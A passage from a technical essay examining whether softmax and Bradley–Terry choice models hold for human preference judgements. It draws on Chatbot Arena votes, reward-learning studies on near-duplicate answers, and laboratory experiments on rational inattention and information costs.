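A failure to reject transitivity is also hard to interpret. As Toyoda (2026) explains in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, most tests take transitivity as the starting hypothesis, so this result may only mean that there were too few data. Toyoda's test instead starts from the hypothesis that transitivity fails, so rejecting that hypothesis supports transitivity. This still wouldn't single out the softmax rule, because weak stochastic transitivity holds in any model where each option has one score and the option with the higher score wins more often. Thurstone's model with independent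 normal noise of equal spread is one example.

### Votes between related chatbots

A much larger test of the product rule uses Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The site gives each model one Bradley–Terry score. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at any votes, they grouped the pairs by how closely the two models were related. They then estimated how far the log-odds in each group exceeded the difference in scores.

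| Pair | Log-odds relative to unrelated pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of one model | 1.37 times | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Two sizes from one generation | 1.26 times | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 times | 1.01 to 1.19 |

For example, the larger version of Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, while the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%. At a multiplier of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%.

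The product rule did well for unrelated models. Bakshi and colleagues compared the log-odds from direct votes with the log-odds implied by votes against shared opponents, and found a slope of 0.99, where the rule requires 1. Normal noise would give nearly the same slope for models of similar strength, so the result supports giving each model a single score more than it supports Gumbel noise.

The effect for related models depends partly on how ties are treated, and the main analysis leaves them out. Voters called a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions of the same model, against 35% for unrelated models. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides lowers the multiplier for versions of the same model from 1.37 to 1.19. A smaller set of 2025 votes on newer models also gave multipliers above 1 for all three groups, though with wide intervals.

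The cause is less clear. Two versions of one model may share noise on each vote, as the two versions of the essay do. But voters also differ in what they like, and related models tend to appeal to the same voters. Bakshi and colleagues say the Arena votes can't separate these explanations.

In nested logit, choices between two options in the same nest follow the ordinary softmax rule with β_k in place of μ, so a multiplier of 1.37 means that μ/β_k is 0.73. With this ratio, the train in Debreu's example would be chosen 38% of the time, which is closer to the softmax rule's 33% than to Debreu's 50%.

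Votes on pairs can't confirm what nested logit predicts for three options, so Bakshi and colleagues had four AI models choose among three answers. When they pooled the choices over all the prompts, a near-copy of one answer took votes mostly from that answer, shifting the log-odds by 0.10. Debreu's preferred solution to the bus example gives a shift of 0.69. Within individual prompts the effect was smaller, and it was clear for only two of the four models.

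### Near-duplicate answers and learned rewards

Duplicates can do more damage when developers use the choices to learn rewards. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 supplied more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the evaluators and was told to favour informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones 30%.

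When each query contained one answer of each kind, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each query contained one short answer and three informative ones, its accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing. The simulated evaluators still chose an informative answer about 70% of the time, but these choices were split among three answers, so each got about 23%, against 30% for the short one. A softmax fit therefore gives the short answer a value 0.25 higher than each of the others. This problem gets worse as a system produces the better kind of answer more often, because the choices are then split among more good answers.

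For standard reward learning, Xu and colleagues found this failure only with three or more answers per query, but some other training methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, for example, treats the log probability that a language model gives to an answer as the answer's reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another. The method makes each answer of the first kind 1.5 times as likely as each of the second. If there are ten answers of the first kind and 100 of the second, the model produces the first kind only 13% of the time, since 15/(15 + 100) is about 0.13. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to word them.

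Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that when evaluators have different tastes, near-duplicates in the data can also change the rewards that standard methods learn from pairwise comparisons. If the data cover every pair equally, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate, and duplicates change the mix of opponents in that average.

Suppose evaluators as a group prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 65% of the time, and are evenly split between A and C. The average win rates are 55% for A and 52.5% for B, so A ranks first. If a near-copy of C is added, with the same results against A and B, A's average falls to 53.3% and B's rises to 56.7%. B now ranks first, even though evaluators still prefer A to B 60% of the time.

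These figures violate the product rule, under which A would beat C 73.6% of the time. If the rule held exactly, one set of values would fit every pair, and extra copies of C wouldn't change those values, except slightly, through the penalty that developers put on large rewards. So whether duplicates matter in pairwise data also depends on whether the product rule holds.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar reversal on synthetic preferences. With two options, the trained system almost always produced the one the majority preferred, but adding a third made it switch to the other of the original two.

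Procaccia and colleagues demonstrated the problem with descriptions of Paris that emphasised food, art or romance. An AI model played evaluators with three tastes. Romance had the highest learned reward at first, but art overtook it when the data included near-copies of some descriptions. Since these evaluators were simulated too, the result doesn't show how often duplicates distort rewards learned from people. To correct the distortion, Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Two near-copies then split one share, and with these weights the rewards for the three topics stayed roughly the same when near-copies were added.

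## Is information priced as the derivation needs? Experiments on attention

Rational inattention yields the softmax rule only if people incur a cost proportional to the mutual information they acquire, known as the Shannon cost. With a different cost, people would still weigh the effort of looking against its benefit but would make different mistakes. Experimenters can test for the Shannon cost in the laboratory, where they know what each option is worth and can vary the rewards.

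### What the Shannon cost implies about mistakes

Suppose a screen shows 100 red and blue balls, and a person earns a reward for saying correctly whether more than 50 are red. Mutual information depends on how likely each answer is in each situation, but not on what the situations look like. The Shannon cost of telling 50 red balls from 51 is therefore no higher than that of telling 40 from 60. The reward is also the same, so a person facing the Shannon cost would err as often with 40 red balls as with 50.

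The derivation implies that consumers' mistakes depend on what is at stake, not on how easy the products are to compare. Suppose one pair of insurance plans differs by $100 in the premium, and another pair differs by $100 because of an exclusion in the small print. Under an exchangeable prior, people would pick the worse plan equally often from both pairs.

Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, call the general property invariance under compression. If every option pays the same in two situations, merging them into one situation with their combined probability leaves the person's behaviour unchanged. Caplin and colleagues prove that this property singles out the Shannon cost within a broad class, the uniformly posterior-separable costs. In this class, the cost of information is the average rise in some strictly convex function T of the person's beliefs:

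K = Σ Q(γ) T(γ) − T(μ),

where μ is the prior and Q(γ) is the probability of ending up with beliefs γ. Setting T to minus λ times the entropy gives the Shannon cost.

It is easiest to see why when T is a sum of terms f(γ(s)), one for each situation s. Write γA and γB for the person's beliefs when they choose A and when they choose B. At the optimum,

f′(γA(s)) − f′(γB(s)) = u(A, s) − u(B, s) + a constant,

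where the constant is the same in every situation. If two situations have the same payoffs, the left side must therefore be the same in both. Invariance also requires the person to choose A equally often in both, which by Bayes' rule makes the ratio of γA(s) to γB(s) the same. But one situation may be much likelier than the other, so the probabilities themselves can differ in size. Multiplying a probability by a given factor must then change f′ by the same amount whatever the probability was, so f′ is a logarithm, by the same step that led from IIA to the entropy price.

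The Shannon cost also determines how fast accuracy rises with the reward. If two situations are equally likely and a correct answer earns r, the log-odds of a correct answer are r/λ, so measuring accuracy at one reward is enough to calculate λ and predict accuracy at every other reward. Csaba (2021), in *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs*, points out that under this cost the proportional response to a small change in incentives is the same whether the options initially differ by $1 or by $1 million.

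### People do adjust their attention

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) ran four experiments with students in New York, using screens of red and blue balls. There was no time limit, and finishing early brought little benefit because participants had to stay until everybody was done. Anyone could get every answer right by counting, but very few people counted precisely.

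Dean and Neligh tested Matějka and McKay's prediction that adding a new option can make an existing one more popular. Each screen showed either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. One option paid 50 points for certain. A second paid slightly more than 50 if there were 51 red balls and less if there were 49. With only these two options, people had little reason to look closely. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, which paid 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51. This made looking closely worthwhile, and people who saw that there were probably 51 red balls could then choose the second option.

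Among 28 participants, the second option's share on screens with 51 red balls rose from 28.3% to 55.6% when the third option was added. No random utility model with fixed values and noise can produce this rise, because it violates regularity. A model in which people receive a noisy signal of fixed quality can't either. The sample is small, but the result favours the view that people choose how closely to look.

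Another experiment varied the reward for a correct answer. On each screen, 52 participants said whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, for 5, 40, 70 or 95 points. Each point gave a 1% chance of winning $40, but only one of the 200 questions, drawn at random, counted for payment. A correct answer was therefore worth about 1 cent at the lowest reward and 19 cents at the highest. Average accuracy rose from 67% to 75%. This is evidence against a fixed capacity for information, which would give the same accuracy at every reward.

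For this experiment, Dean and Neligh also checked two conditions that hold if a person attends optimally, whatever the formula for the cost of information. People must choose each answer more often when it is correct than when it is wrong, and their accuracy must not fall as the reward rises. Of the participants, 81% showed no significant violation of either condition. The conditions are easy to meet, as Dean and Neligh acknowledge, so this result gives only modest support to optimal attention and none to the Shannon cost in particular.

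### Accuracy rises too slowly

The log-odds of a correct answer are 0.708 at 67% accuracy, so a reward of 5 points implies a λ of 7.1. With this λ, a reward of 95 points should raise the log-odds to 13.5, or about one mistake in 700,000 answers. Participants actually got one answer in four wrong, so their log-odds were 1.10, which implies a λ of 86.

The softmax rule with a fixed β makes the same failed prediction. An analyst who estimated β from the 5-point questions and applied it to the 95-point questions would conclude that a correct answer was worth only 7.8 points.

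Part of the discrepancy could come from averaging over different people. Some participants were close to guessing at every reward, and others were nearly always right even for 5 points. If both groups have constant but very different information prices, average accuracy can rise slowly even though each person follows the Shannon prediction. Dean and Neligh therefore compared pairs of rewards within each person. Many individuals still departed from the Shannon prediction, most often by responding too little. Out of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly too slowly in 66 and too fast in 8. The slides for Dean (2022), *Rational Inattention Lecture 5*, compare the lowest and highest rewards and show a less one-sided result, with 44% of participants adjusting too slowly and 19% too quickly.

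A fixed λ seems unable to fit the averages, even though people may not value points in proportion to their number. Dean and Neligh paid in chances of a prize because, under expected utility theory, a chance 19 times as large is worth 19 times as much. Many people treat small chances as larger than they are, but for a fixed λ to fit, they would have to value a 95% chance of $40 at only 1.55 times as much as a 5% chance, which seems far too little.

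Caplin and Dean, in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, had already found that people respond less to incentives than the Shannon cost implies. The two findings aren't independent, though, because Dean and Neligh's paper grew out of the same programme of experiments.

In a further experiment, Dean and Neligh varied the prior instead of the reward. Under any uniformly posterior-separable cost, a small change in the prior leaves the beliefs at which people choose unchanged, as in the earlier example where the person was 88.1% sure in every case. Once the prior makes them surer than that, they should stop looking. The experiment had 54 people distinguish 47 red balls from 53 for $10, with priors of 50%, 60%, 75% and 85%. Dean and Neligh used the even prior to estimate how sure each person was when choosing. At the other three priors, between 33% and 46% of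 those who should have stopped looking always gave the likelier answer, compared with 3% to 14% of those who should have kept looking. This difference is in the predicted direction, but most of the people who should have stopped did not. Among those who should have kept looking, beliefs mostly stayed about the same, changing significantly in one of six comparisons. Variation in difficulty from screen to screen would also produce apparent violations, so the evidence on this whole class of costs is mixed.

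### Nearby situations are easier to confuse

To test invariance under compression, Dean and Neligh used between 8 and 20 equally likely numbers of red balls, centred on 50. Participants earned $10 for saying correctly whether there were more than 50. With the Shannon cost, accuracy should be the same for every number. But the 23 participants made more mistakes near 50, and in a regression, accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points with each additional ball of distance from 50. Averaging over people can't explain this, because if each person's accuracy were the same for every number, the average would be too.

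Dewan and Neligh (2020) had people count dots without time pressure and also found that invariance under compression fails. Psychologists have long known of a similar pattern in a common task where people watch moving dots and judge their overall direction. Accuracy rises smoothly as more of the dots move together. Under the Shannon cost, there would instead be a sudden jump from one answer to the other, with a constant error rate on each side.

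These are all perceptual tasks, where physical likeness is obvious. Many choices don't have a comparable scale. If an employer knows that one of four references is forged, the case where the first is forged may be no closer to the case where the second is forged than to the case where the fourth is. Perceptual distance gives no reason to reject the Shannon cost in such cases, although one forgery may still be easier to spot than another. The slow response to rewards is a separate problem, because that experiment had only two situations and so only one distance.

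### Rival costs and the mistakes they predict

Hébert and Woodford, in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs* (2020), allow some situations to be harder to tell apart than others. They divide the situations into overlapping neighbourhoods X₁, X₂ and so on. The cost is

Σ κ_k μ(X_k) I_k,

where μ(X_k) is the prior probability of neighbourhood k, κ_k is its price, and I_k is the mutual information between the signal and the situation, given that the situation is in that neighbourhood. Situations that share more neighbourhoods are more expensive to distinguish.

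Suppose there are 49, 50, 51 or 52 red balls with equal probability, and the person earns 1 for saying correctly whether there are more than 50. One neighbourhood contains all four situations, and each adjacent pair forms another. Let all the prices be κ = 2/3. Write x for the accuracy with 50 or 51 red balls, y for the accuracy with 49 or 52, m for the average of x and y, and L for the log-odds. Setting the derivatives of the net payoff to zero gives

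1/κ = 3L(x) − L(m) = 2L(y) − L(m).

The log-odds of a correct answer are therefore 1.5 times as high in the outer situations as in the inner ones. The person is right 70.1% of the time with 50 red balls and 78.2% of the time with 49, although the correct answer and the reward are the same. A Shannon cost with the same average accuracy gives 74.1% for both. Equal prices are realistic, because Dean and Neligh estimated from their data on many situations that the price is 5.40 for the large neighbourhood and 5.04 for the adjacent pairs.

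Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz start from the idea that information has a constant marginal cost. Two independent pieces of evidence cost the sum of their separate costs, and an inquiry that goes ahead half the time costs half as much. The Shannon cost violates the first of these. A tip from the friend who is right three times in four supplies 0.131 units of information, but a second friend of the same quality adds only 0.099, so the second tip costs about a quarter less. Together with two technical requirements, constant marginal cost implies the formula

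Σ b(s,t) D(P_s‖P_t),

where P_s is the distribution of signals in situation s, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different situations. The coefficient b(s,t) sets how hard it is to tell s from t. For numbers on a line, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz propose making it proportional to 1/(s − t)².

Csaba keeps invariance under compression and changes the response to incentives instead. Mutual information is the smallest average relative entropy of the signal distributions P_s to any single distribution q. Csaba replaces relative entropy with Rényi divergence and obtains α-mutual information,

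min over q of (1/(α − 1)) log Σ μ(s) P_s(i)^α q(i)^(1−α),

where the sum runs over all situations s and signals i. As α approaches 1, this becomes ordinary mutual information. It isn't posterior-separable for other values of α, so it falls outside the class in the theorem of Caplin and colleagues. Dean and Neligh consider a simpler change, which is to raise mutual information to a power σ.

The table compares these costs. The second and third columns show accuracy in the four-situation example, with prices set so that average accuracy is 74.1%. The last column shows predicted accuracy at 95 points for a person who must tell 49 red balls from 51 and is right 67% of the time at 5 points.

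| Cost of information | Accuracy with 50 or 51 red | Accuracy with 49 or 52 red | Accuracy at 95 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.999999 |
| Neighbourhood-based | 0.701 | 0.782 | 0.999999 |
| Constant marginal cost | 0.686 | 0.797 | 0.980 |
| α-mutual information, α = ½ | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.987 |
| Mutual information to the power 4.23 | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.748 |

The observed accuracy at 95 points was 75%. Only the last cost gives a prediction close to this, and Dean and Neligh chose its exponent, 4.23, to fit these data. Lowering α doesn't help much, since the predicted accuracy stays above 96% however small α is. With α = 2 the person would stop making mistakes at about 8 points, because under this cost, unlike the Shannon cost, it can be optimal to become certain of the answer.

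Changing the exponent corrects only the response to incentives, and neighbourhoods correct only the effect of distance, so Dean and Neligh combined the two. Dean's slides give later estimates for both experiments together and score the models by the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Shannon cost | 1,681 |
| Neighbourhoods | 722 |
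| Neighbourhoods with an exponent | 423 |
| Neighbourhoods with generalised entropy | 397 |

Generalised entropy is a family of measures that includes Shannon's. In the 2018 paper's individual-level results, the Shannon cost best described 29% of participants in the rewards experiment and 17% in the distance experiment. The published version, by Dean and Neligh (2023), also concludes that behaviour is inconsistent with a cost proportional to mutual information.

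If the cost of information rises faster than mutual information, Matějka and McKay's formula keeps its form, but λ is now the marginal cost. This marginal cost is higher when the stakes are higher, so β falls as rewards rise. The softmax rule can still describe each choice problem, but no single β fits all of them.

### Gathering evidence over time

The coding argument for the Shannon cost assumes that someone who knows the answers can encode them efficiently. Sequential sampling is more realistic: a person takes in evidence gradually and stops when more evidence isn't worth the time. Caplin and colleagues cite results by Stephen Morris and Philipp Strack, and by Hébert and Woodford, which derive posterior-separable costs from optimal sequential learning. If each small step costs as much as it raises T on average, the expected total cost is the average of T at the final beliefs minus T at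 the prior, whatever route the person's beliefs took.

This supports the class, but it doesn't single out the Shannon cost. Suppose a person watches a steady stream of evidence about which of two situations holds, at a fixed cost per minute. If p is their probability for one of the situations, Morris and Strack's result gives

T(p) = c(2p − 1) log(p/(1 − p)),

where c depends on the quality of the evidence and the cost of time. With even prior odds, this is Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz's cost, so it leads to an accuracy of 98.0% in the last column of the earlier table. To obtain the Shannon cost, a minute of watching would have to cost an amount proportional to p(1 − p). A person who was 90% sure would then find a minute only 36% as costly as a person who was undecided, and I know of no reason to expect that.

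### The Shannon cost as a benchmark

Defenders can reply that the Shannon cost was never meant as an exact description. Caplin and colleagues, who themselves list evidence against it, value it as an ideal in which only information relevant to payoffs matters. It has one parameter, makes models easy to solve, and predicts some behaviour that people do show, such as ignoring some options completely. Csaba also cites work showing that invariance matters for whether equilibria are efficient in large games with incomplete information.

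That is a good case for using the cost to study what attention does to a market, but a weaker one for using it to infer values, because an error in the cost becomes an error in the inferred values. Gualdani and Sinha (2020), in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, found in simulations that wrong assumptions about what people know can lead to estimates of their preferences that are far from the truth. They instead leave the information unrestricted and report every set of preferences compatible with the choices. When they applied this method to the 2017 British general election, it did not clearly support several conclusions about voters that followed from assuming either full information or none.

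### Recent estimates

Newer work mostly measures the effects of costly attention without testing the Shannon cost. Wang's estimates for online workers, for example, assume that cost. In Wang's simulations based on these estimates, halving the price of information raises the average probability of taking a job from 2.6% to 8.9%, and making information free raises it to 12.9%. Workers' responsiveness to pay, measured as an elasticity over a doubling of pay, falls from 0.287 to 0.068 when the price is halved and to 0.037 when information is free.

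Wang also describes a 2025 study by Weber and colleagues of how households and firms respond when researchers give them information about inflation. The information changes their expectations less when inflation is high, and there is evidence that more of them already know it at such times. This fits the idea that people pay more attention to inflation when it matters more, which the Shannon cost and its alternatives all predict.

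## Do the assumptions hold for people who compare and rate AI outputs?

Judging two AI-written answers differs from judging red and blue balls because there is often no agreed right answer, evaluators usually earn the same whichever answer they choose, and they can see some features, such as length, before reading. These differences matter because each derivation of the softmax rule assumes something about the chooser or about what the modeller knows.

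### How steady evaluators are

The maximum-entropy argument requires the evaluator's average shortfall, which a developer can't calculate without knowing the values. The developer could measure it on test questions with known answers, but applying that figure to other questions assumes that evaluators are equally reliable on them. A fixed shortfall also gives a different β for each choice set, so in practice β, rather than the shortfall, has to stay the same.

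β differs a lot between people even in a simple task. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons of tilted bars, choosing the bar closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so one can read β directly from how fast the log-odds rise with the gap. It ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At a gap of one step, the softmax rule with these values has the least consistent person picking the better bar 61% of the time and the most consistent 94%. Essays aren't bars, but there is little reason to expect evaluators of essays to be more alike.

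Evaluators also change their minds about the same pair of answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called that answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it only slightly better. An evaluator who picks the better answer with a fixed probability of 0.8 on each occasion would repeat 68% of their choices, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

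With only ten people, the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. A switch to "about the same" also counted as a change of mind. Still, the result is evidence against the strictest version of McFadden's reading, under which people would have repeated every choice.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used another method to test how firmly people hold such judgements. Fifty participants compared AI responses and then explained their choices. On four trials per participant, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice 91.0% of the 200 swaps. But Wu didn't ask them to choose again, so the result doesn't measure how noisy their choices were.

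Evaluators may also get better with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) model a person who applies the softmax rule to their current estimates of the values, which approach the true values over time. They prove that a developer who averages the person's choices can still recover the values in the long run, because the early mistakes become a shrinking share of the data. A few dozen judgements from each evaluator may be too few for this result to apply.

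### Answers that are harder to judge than others

The Gumbel derivation assumes that the random terms are independent and have the same spread for every answer. The votes between related chatbots already give reason to doubt independence. Equal spread is also doubtful, because a reader can assess a short factual answer quickly but may badly overrate or underrate a long technical one.

Xing separates comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hard to see. A 55–45 split, for instance, could come from a gap in value of 0.2 at β = 1 or a gap of 2 at β = 0.1. A developer who assumes β = 1 for every comparison would infer a gap of 0.2 in both cases. This mistake matters most for answers that are fluent but subtly wrong, because the difference that raters miss may be the one the developer cares about.

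It can also put the answers in the wrong order. In an example from Xing, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. A might, for instance, be correct but technical, so that evaluators struggle to compare it with the others, while B and C are easy to compare.

| Pair | Gap in value | β for this pair | Choose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 59.9% |
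| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88.1% |

Most evaluators pick the better answer in every pair. But B wins 64.1% of its comparisons on average and A wins 59.9%, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks B first. Collecting more votes wouldn't change this ranking, because these percentages are exact probabilities rather than sample estimates.

Fitting a separate β for each pair doesn't solve the problem. Xing proves that many combinations of values, βs and prior leanings fit the same pairwise choices, because the probabilities depend only on the prior leaning plus β times the difference in value.

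### What the evaluator has at stake

In the derivations from an entropy term and from rational inattention, the values are what the chooser stands to gain. What paid evaluators gain may have little to do with the quality of the answers. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* earned $14 an hour regardless of which answers they preferred. Someone who cared only about money, and whose work nobody checked, would have no reason to read the answers.

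Most evaluators presumably care somewhat about doing the job well. Suppose an evaluator acts as though they personally gained a fraction s of the gap in value between two answers. With an exchangeable prior, their log-odds of picking the better answer are s/λ times the gap. If the gap is 2 and λ is 1, an evaluator with s = 1 picks the better answer 88.1% of the time, and one with s = 0.25 picks it only 62.2% of the time. A developer who assumed β = 1 would infer a gap of 0.5 from the second evaluator's choices, although the true gap is 2.

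A low s doesn't distort the inferred values if it is the same for every comparison, because choices don't determine the scale of the values anyway. An s that varies between comparisons does distort them. If evaluators take more care over medical questions than over poems, the developer will overestimate how much medical answers differ in quality compared with poems.

Paying a bonus for correct choices gives evaluators more reason to be accurate, but it conflicts with Bradley–Terry. The bonus is the same whether the better answer is far better or barely better, so under the Shannon cost, an evaluator who works for the bonus is equally accurate on every pair. Suppose three answers are worth 10, 1 and 0, and the evaluator picks the better one 80% of the time in each pair. The Bradley–Terry fit then places neighbouring answers 0.97 apart, just as it would if they were worth 2, 1 and 0.

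In practice the bonus may depend on only a few check questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. They received a bonus if they answered all the checks correctly. Half of them got checks that told them what to answer, and the other half got real comparisons in which a reward model gave one response a probability above 99.99% of being better. The real comparisons were better at distinguishing careful annotators. An annotator who can recognise the checks can earn the bonus without reading the other pairs. Even if annotators can't recognise the checks, the bonus rewards correct answers only on pairs where the difference is obvious.

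Higher stakes may not make raters much more accurate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which a bonus for correct ratings didn't raise raters' overall accuracy, with or without AI help. With one kind of help, accuracy was 72.4% with the bonus and 73.3% without it. This resembles the slow response to rewards that Dean and Neligh found in the laboratory. But the task had right answers, unlike most preference judgements, and comparing a bonus with no bonus can't show how β changes with the stakes.

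*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking evaluators against experts works poorly when evaluators legitimately disagree, and proposes checking whether each evaluator's own ratings are consistent instead. This would catch people who click at random, but it would miss an evaluator who always picks the longer answer without reading either.

### What evaluators see before they read

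Rational inattention gives the plain softmax rule only if the two answers are interchangeable before the evaluator examines them. Answers shown on a screen rarely meet this condition. If evaluators have learned that longer or tidier answers tend to be better, they favor one answer from the start. This adds a constant to the value part of the log-odds, as in the earlier example with a 70% prior.

Compar:IA, a website run by the French government, lets people vote between answers from two anonymous AI models. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 of its French-language votes, leaving out ties. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a score for each AI model and terms for differences in presentation between the two answers. In the full analysis, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11.0% higher odds of winning, and an answer whose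 vocabulary was one standard deviation more varied had 16.8% higher odds. These effects would raise an even chance of winning to about 52.6% and 53.9%, respectively.

Small effects on single votes can still change a ranking, because some AI models use heavy formatting in every answer. After the full adjustment, 36 of 116 models moved at least ten places, and one fell 48.

These results don't show that bold text is a bias, because it may make an answer easier to use and so belong in the value. When Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside benchmarks, the adjusted one was not clearly a better measure of capability. They also found that bold text mattered much less in conversations with several turns, while vocabulary mattered about as much. This is roughly what one would expect if bold text affected first impressions that fade as people read, since nobody can judge vocabulary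 at a glance. But users decide whether to continue a conversation, so the longer conversations may differ in other ways.

The order of the answers, at least, doesn't seem to bias the results on this website. The first answer won 49.94% of the votes, which rules out a general preference for one side of the screen. Individual voters could still favour the left or the right and cancel each other out.

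### Evaluators with opposed tastes

Developers usually fit one reward model to the judgements of many people. Suppose three evaluators rank answers A, B and C as follows, and each always chooses according to their own ranking.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | A | B | C |
| Evaluator 2 | B | C | A |
| Evaluator 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose a group of evaluators, each perfectly consistent, prefers A to B in two thirds of their judgements, B to C in two thirds, and C to A in two thirds. The Marquis de Condorcet described such majority cycles in the eighteenth century. No single softmax rule fits these judgements. Under softmax, odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and for B over C multiply to give 4 to 1 for A over C, but the actual odds are 1 to 2. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same value, so it predicts a 50% chance for either answer in every comparison,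 even though each evaluator always makes the same choice. A separate softmax rule for each evaluator, with that person's own values and a high enough β, can fit their choices as closely as one likes.

Pooling can distort the values without producing a cycle. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the term hidden context for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is judging. In its main example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and lose 1 when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it is worth 1.2 on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so Bradley–Terry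 gives it a value 1.39 lower than leaving it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if developers draw pairs uniformly at random, the result under hidden context is again the ranking by average win rate, which made near-duplicates matter earlier. This ranking is the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate more points the higher each voter ranks them. It matches the ranking by average value if the hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every option. Otherwise the two rankings can disagree, even if the majority in every pair prefers the option with the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, because a comparison records which option a person prefers but not by how much.

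Siththaranjan and colleagues then looked for the effect in a public data set in which people judged which response was more helpful in half the comparisons and which was less harmful in the other half. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. A model trained only on the helpfulness judgements scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts. The figure was 3.7% after training only on the harmlessness judgements and 25.1% after training on both. They also trained a model that gives each response a range of possible values instead of one. Judging responses by the low end of that range reduced the figure to 13.4%, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

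Later work has shown limits to both the theorem and the remedy. Chatbot developers don't usually draw pairs uniformly, because they compare responses that their own system tends to produce. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) reports experiments on models that predict the outcomes of actions. When the pairs came mostly from the model's own predictions, the fitted order differed from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions. The judgements did not come from human evaluators, but the sampling problem is the same. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out a limit of the remedy, which is that a range of values for each response doesn't record which values belong to the same person. The ranges can show that people disagree about two responses, but not whether the same people object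 to both.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two responses can't identify the mix of tastes among evaluators, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. For example, half of one population might rank three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, while in a second population all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations. But if people choose from all three answers at once, nobody in the first population picks B, while a third of the second does. Linking several votes to the same person would also help, but pooled data sets often don't allow it.

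Collecting many opinions on each item addresses part of the problem. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) presents 31,250 human judgements of AI responses, with several people judging each item, and finds that how much people disagree varies substantially between items. But an even split could mean either that everyone is unsure or that two camps are each certain. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, because people who are certain would repeat their answers.

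### What the votes show

Xing tested whether any single set of scores could explain votes on Chatbot Arena. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 AI models. If the product rule holds, the log-odds around any closed loop of models add up to zero. Xing split the variation in the log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part that they can't. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation. In 2,000 simulated sets of votes that followed Bradley–Terry exactly, the cyclic part averaged 2.5% by chance, and the probability of it reaching at least the observed share was 0.008.

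A single score per model doesn't fit the votes exactly, but it comes close. The relative entropy of the real votes to the best fit is 0.0024 per vote, and part of that is sampling noise. For the three evaluators in the cycle, it is 0.057, about 24 times as large. The evidence against a single score weakens to p = 0.06 if each tie counts as half a win for each side.

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports a full cycle in the Arena votes among three early chatbots, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-Snoozy. With so many possible triples, some cycles would appear by chance. In Xing's data, no single cycle of three stood out after accounting for the number of cycles examined.

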